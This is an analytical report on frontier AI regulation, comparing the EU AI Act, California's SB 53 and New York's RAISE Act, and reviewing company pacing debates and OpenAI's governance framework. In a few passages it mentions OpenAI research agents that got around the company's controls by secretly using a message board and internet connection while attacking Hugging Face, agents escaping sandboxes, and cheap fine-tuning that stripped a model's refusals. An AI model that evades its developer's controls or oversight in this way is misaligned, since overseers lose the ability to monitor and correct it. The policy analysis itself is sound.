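Amodei (2026) defended Anthropic's strategy at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that a leading company can pull the industry towards better safety practices, though he admitted that being ahead also speeds up the field. He believed Anthropic's record supported the strategy, and wrote that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead. He proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, but called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic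 would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. This promise is much weaker than the one from 2023 because it does not specify a test, a level of risk or who would decide.

Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's lead encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as to copy its safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best of those practices inadequate. Amodei had conceded that a company in second place can still influence its competitors, though less strongly.

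Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States could not slow down alone for long enough without losing its lead. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

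A domestic slowdown looks much more useful if one or two years of safety work would be enough, as Amodei hopes. If the work would take ten years, a promise to pause wouldn't provide enough time even if every American developer kept it, and the companies would need an agreement that included China.

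## What the law requires of developers

Unlike a company's promise, a law can bind every developer in its territory. But the main current laws mostly require each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. They don't set a level of danger at which every developer must stop. The computing thresholds in the table refer to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

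| Question | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Which models get the strictest rules? | Above 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the European Commission | Above 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
| Does the developer's own later training count? | Yes, as part of the same model | Yes, towards the total | Yes, towards the total |
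| Does internal use count? | Sometimes | Yes, through confidential summaries | Yes, through confidential summaries |
| What if the risk is too high? | Under a voluntary code, don't go ahead until it is acceptable | Follow your own framework | Follow your own framework |
| How soon must a developer report a serious incident? | Without undue delay; within 2 days in some cases under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
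| What is the maximum fine? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Which models the laws cover

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The law presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces these rules, interprets them. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

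A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. It can learn this before training ends, since companies plan their computing in advance. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it can't base that argument on safeguards it has built or plans to build. The classification therefore depends on what the model can do, and safeguards count only when the developer shows how it manages the risk.

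The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times as high, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same threshold as California. In both states, most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The state laws count raw operations, not effective compute, so better algorithms can bring dangerous models below the threshold. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with only 10²⁵ operations after about two years. If it falls 16-fold a year, this would take ten months. The European Commission can respond by designating a smaller model as a systemic risk. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must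 recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to change them.

The EU threshold may cover models that are no longer near the frontier. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk.

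### Fine-tuning by the developer and by others

Under the EU's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run. It still counts as the same model after any later changes by the original developer, including fine-tuning, so the developer can't avoid its duties by giving an update a new name. The developer has to assess the model's risk continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before important decisions. The guidelines don't specify how long the intervals should be.

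California counts the computation used in later training, as well as pre-training, toward its frontier-model threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A model that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations in pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total, so it counts as a frontier model even though neither stage alone exceeds the threshold.

A developer in California must also publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The law doesn't define this phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company that chooses a loose rule for retesting its models can therefore also reduce how often it must publish these reports.

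Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes its "provider", with legal duties of their own, only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, states that this threshold never applies to the original developer.

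Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A third of that is 3 × 10²⁵.

| Change to the model | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning | Same model; the developer's duties continue | The total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶, so it becomes a frontier model |
| Another company fine-tunes it with 9 × 10²² operations (0.1%) | The company doesn't become a provider | The total stays below 10²⁶ |
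| Another company trains it further with 4 × 10²⁵ operations (44%) | The company becomes a provider and must manage systemic risk | The total reaches 1.3 × 10²⁶, but the company probably isn't a "frontier developer" |

In the last case, the second company would not be a frontier developer under California law, because a developer qualifies only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The company used only 4 × 10²⁵ operations, although training the finished model took more than three times as many in total. In the EU, the same company would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

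If an outsider doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation was used to train an original model with systemic risk, the EU threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In this example, that is one-ninth of the threshold based on the actual figure, so the outsider has a good reason to ask the original developer for it.

The one-third rule is a poor guide to danger. The tester who removed most of Kimi K2.5's refusals spent less than $500 on computing. That is about 0.001% of even the $50 million that Davidson and colleagues cited for GPT-4, while a third would be nearly $17 million. Also, if three companies in turn each added 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to the model in the example, they would increase its training compute by 83% without any of them passing the threshold.

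The Commission accepts that few modifications now meet the criterion, and calls it "primarily forward-looking". Its motive is reasonable, because a low threshold would impose heavy duties on thousands of small businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes. In its guidelines, the Commission also justifies the threshold by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. On that reading, a company that publishes a model's weights has to consider cheap adversarial fine-tuning in its risk assessment, since nobody else will have a legal duty to do so.

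Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a company from these duties. The Act relieves some open-source developers of paperwork, but not if their models pose systemic risk.

### Models used only inside a company

European law is least clear about models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. But the Commission counts a model as put on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

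This rule might cover a model that writes most of the code for a public chatbot, but not one that only runs experiments. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face is hard to classify because OpenAI never intended to release it. If a company does plan to sell a model, its duty to assess the risk begins when pre-training starts.

California covers internal use more explicitly. A large developer must describe in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it reviews the evidence before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. New York has almost the same rule, but a new office in its Department of Financial Services must agree to any schedule other than every three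 months.

Neither state requires a particular test before a company first uses a model. A company could start using a model in January and send its summary in March. The public won't see the summary, because both states exempt these documents from their public-records laws. An earlier version of the California bill would have required public disclosure, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Keeping the summaries confidential may encourage companies to be frank and protects details that would help thieves, but it leaves a small state office as the only outside reader.

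### When the risk is too high

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

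A developer that follows the code must decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead with development, release or use. If it isn't, the developer must take corrective action, according to a summary by Validaitor, a compliance vendor. It can restrict who may use the model or add safeguards, and then reassess the risk. This requirement is the closest any of the three regimes comes to a legally backed if-then commitment. It also covers development, so a developer can't comply simply by keeping a dangerous model off the market.

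However, the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. These should be measurable and justified, but two companies could choose very different levels.

The code also requires independent evaluators to test the model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exceptions. A developer may skip outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Similarity depends on benchmark results and on features such as the model's architecture. Usually only the developer has that information, so it will mostly compare its own models.

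The second exception saves work on small updates, but models with similar benchmark scores can still differ in specialised skills. A "similarly safe or safer" model may also be exempt from the code's requirement to publish a summary of the risk assessment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If a model is wrongly judged to be similar, it could therefore avoid both the outside test and the published summary that might have revealed the mistake.

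The two states require large developers to describe their thresholds, explain what protections follow from a bad result, and do what they have described. Neither state requires a developer to find the risk acceptable. A company that continues when its framework requires a halt could be fined, but if the framework only promises to consider a halt, the state has little to enforce.

Companies may also rewrite their frameworks. Within 30 days of a material change, they must publish the new version with a justification. This should make it harder to drop a commitment silently, as Zhu found companies often do. But neither state requires a marked-up comparison or lets officials reject a weaker version.

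Both states considered stronger rules. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have required safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A draft of SB 53 still required annual audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law doesn't require them.

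New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban and replaced the act's text with one modelled on California's.

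Her objection had some merit, since "unreasonable risk" is vague and only a court could have told a company what it meant. The amended act is no more specific about how much risk is too much, but it solves this problem by letting the developer decide.

### What the states count as catastrophic

Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

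Automating AI research isn't on this list. Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met its automated-research threshold didn't by itself trigger any specific duty under California's law. The company would still have to consider whether models doing its research could escape control, but the law has no rule about the speed of progress.

The definition does avoid one mistake that companies can make with marginal risk, which is to discount the help their model gives because a competitor's model gives the same help. A developer may disregard information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a general-purpose AI model.

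### Reporting an incident

The deadlines look strict, but they apply only to events that meet a narrow definition. In both states, a "critical safety incident" can be any of the following:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- actual harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

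The last item excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out.

It isn't clear that OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under this definition. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, so the only remaining ground for reporting is deception. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception of the company. But lawyers could dispute whether secretly using a message board and an internet connection counts as a "deceptive technique", and how much the incident increased the risk of catastrophe.

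If it did count, California's 15 days would have started when OpenAI discovered the incident. The company learned on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, so the deadline would have been 4 August. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July if the act had been in force, though that clock can start earlier, once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Neither deadline would have led OpenAI to report the warning signs of late May to a regulator.

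The European code sets shorter reporting deadlines for some incidents. A developer has two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute. The developer must also keep its reports up to date and save them for at least five years.

A broader definition of a reportable incident, with a simpler first report, would be more useful for learning about new dangers. Companies could then report serious near misses, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, before anyone is harmed. Regulators would receive more reports of trivial incidents, but there are few enough leading developers to make this manageable.

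### How OpenAI fits its practice to these duties

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. The document serves as its official framework in California and as the public summary of its safety framework in the EU. An American subsidiary is responsible for complying with the California rules, and an Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the EU rules.

| Legal requirement | What OpenAI's framework provides | What OpenAI still decides |
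|---|---|---|
| Define thresholds for dangerous abilities | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Where the tiers lie, and whether a model has reached one |
| Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable (EU code) | No deployment if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level | What level is acceptable |
| Involve outside assessors | OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for input | Whether to ask, and whom |
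| Manage risks from internal use (California) | Covers some internal models that might get around oversight | Which models and risks to include |
| Publish changes to the framework | A changelog, with reasons, within 30 days of a material update | Which updates are material |
| Review the framework every year | An assessment at least every 12 months | Whether the framework is still adequate |

Legal pressure has made OpenAI address more risks. Its older Preparedness Framework has no category for manipulation, while the newer document includes election interference and other campaigns to distort people's behaviour. But OpenAI hasn't set tiers for manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release is a better response to most of these risks than testing beforehand. Most of its tiers for loss of control are exploratory.

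In two places, OpenAI's wording seems narrower than the rules it is meant to satisfy. California requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for the oversight risk. The European code normally requires independent evaluators, but OpenAI says only that it may consult them. The company may do more in practice, as it did with Astra.

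A more important difference is that OpenAI promises in the Preparedness Framework to halt development when a model reaches the Critical level, but makes no such promise for the newer document's third tier for cyberattacks, which describes almost the same abilities. OpenAI may continue developing a model that reaches that tier if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

This matters because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the newer document as that framework. If the state argued that OpenAI should have stopped work on Astra in August, the company could reply that its promise to halt was never part of its legal framework. The attorney general might answer that the older Preparedness Framework also meets the law's definition, which covers any documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) calls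 that document the "foundation" of its approach, which would help the state's case. No court has settled whether the promise to halt, the company's firmest, has legal force.

A company may have a legitimate reason to separate the two documents. If it risks a fine for every commitment it fails to meet, it may prefer to promise less, and a separate policy lets it aim higher than the law requires. But readers should check which document a promise is in before assuming that a regulator can enforce it.

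### Fines, staff and regulators

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the strictest state rules to apply, would pay at most $1 million, or 0.2% of that revenue, for a violation in California. The state's legislature reduced the maximum from $10 million. New York's original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company that breaks several rules could face several fines, and the bad publicity might hurt it more than the fines.

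New York will also require large developers to register. They must file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and help pay for the office that supervises them. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it operates without a current statement. It can also adopt new rules and ask companies for more information, so the requirements could become stricter without another vote by the legislature.

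A company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to €300 million under Article 101 of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that neither state gives its regulators. The Commission doesn't expect to use its formal powers often. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's specialist department, has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and will turn to enforcement when those aren't enough. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

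Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026). A single regulator can therefore examine a chatbot and its model together, which makes sense when the danger depends on both.

Enforcement in the United States will probably depend heavily on employees, because outsiders can't see most of what the laws cover. California protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on the company's response. An earlier draft of the bill also protected contractors, but the version that passed does not. New York's amended act has no equivalent whistleblower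 provisions.

Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This may be one of the more useful rules because it covers what a company tells the public about managing its risks, even in a voluntary policy that is separate from the framework the law requires.

### The federal government's voluntary system

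No federal statute imposes comparable duties, and President Trump has tried to limit what the states can do. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. But California's law doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could replace much of it by passing a statute.

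A second executive order, in June 2026, called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners.

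*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis published by Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The description fits because a company may legally refuse to share a model before release, but it now knows that the government can take its products off the market. A cautious company will therefore seek approval first, much as it would if it needed a licence.

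Unlike the state laws, this gives power over a release to someone who loses no money from a delay. The government may also have classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that no company can see.

Unlike an ordinary licensing system, the arrangement has no published standards, deadlines or way to appeal. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published standards, developers can't prepare for a particular test, and outsiders can't tell whether the government is holding back the most dangerous models or treating similar companies differently. The arrangement also centres on release, so it does little about the dangers of internal use.
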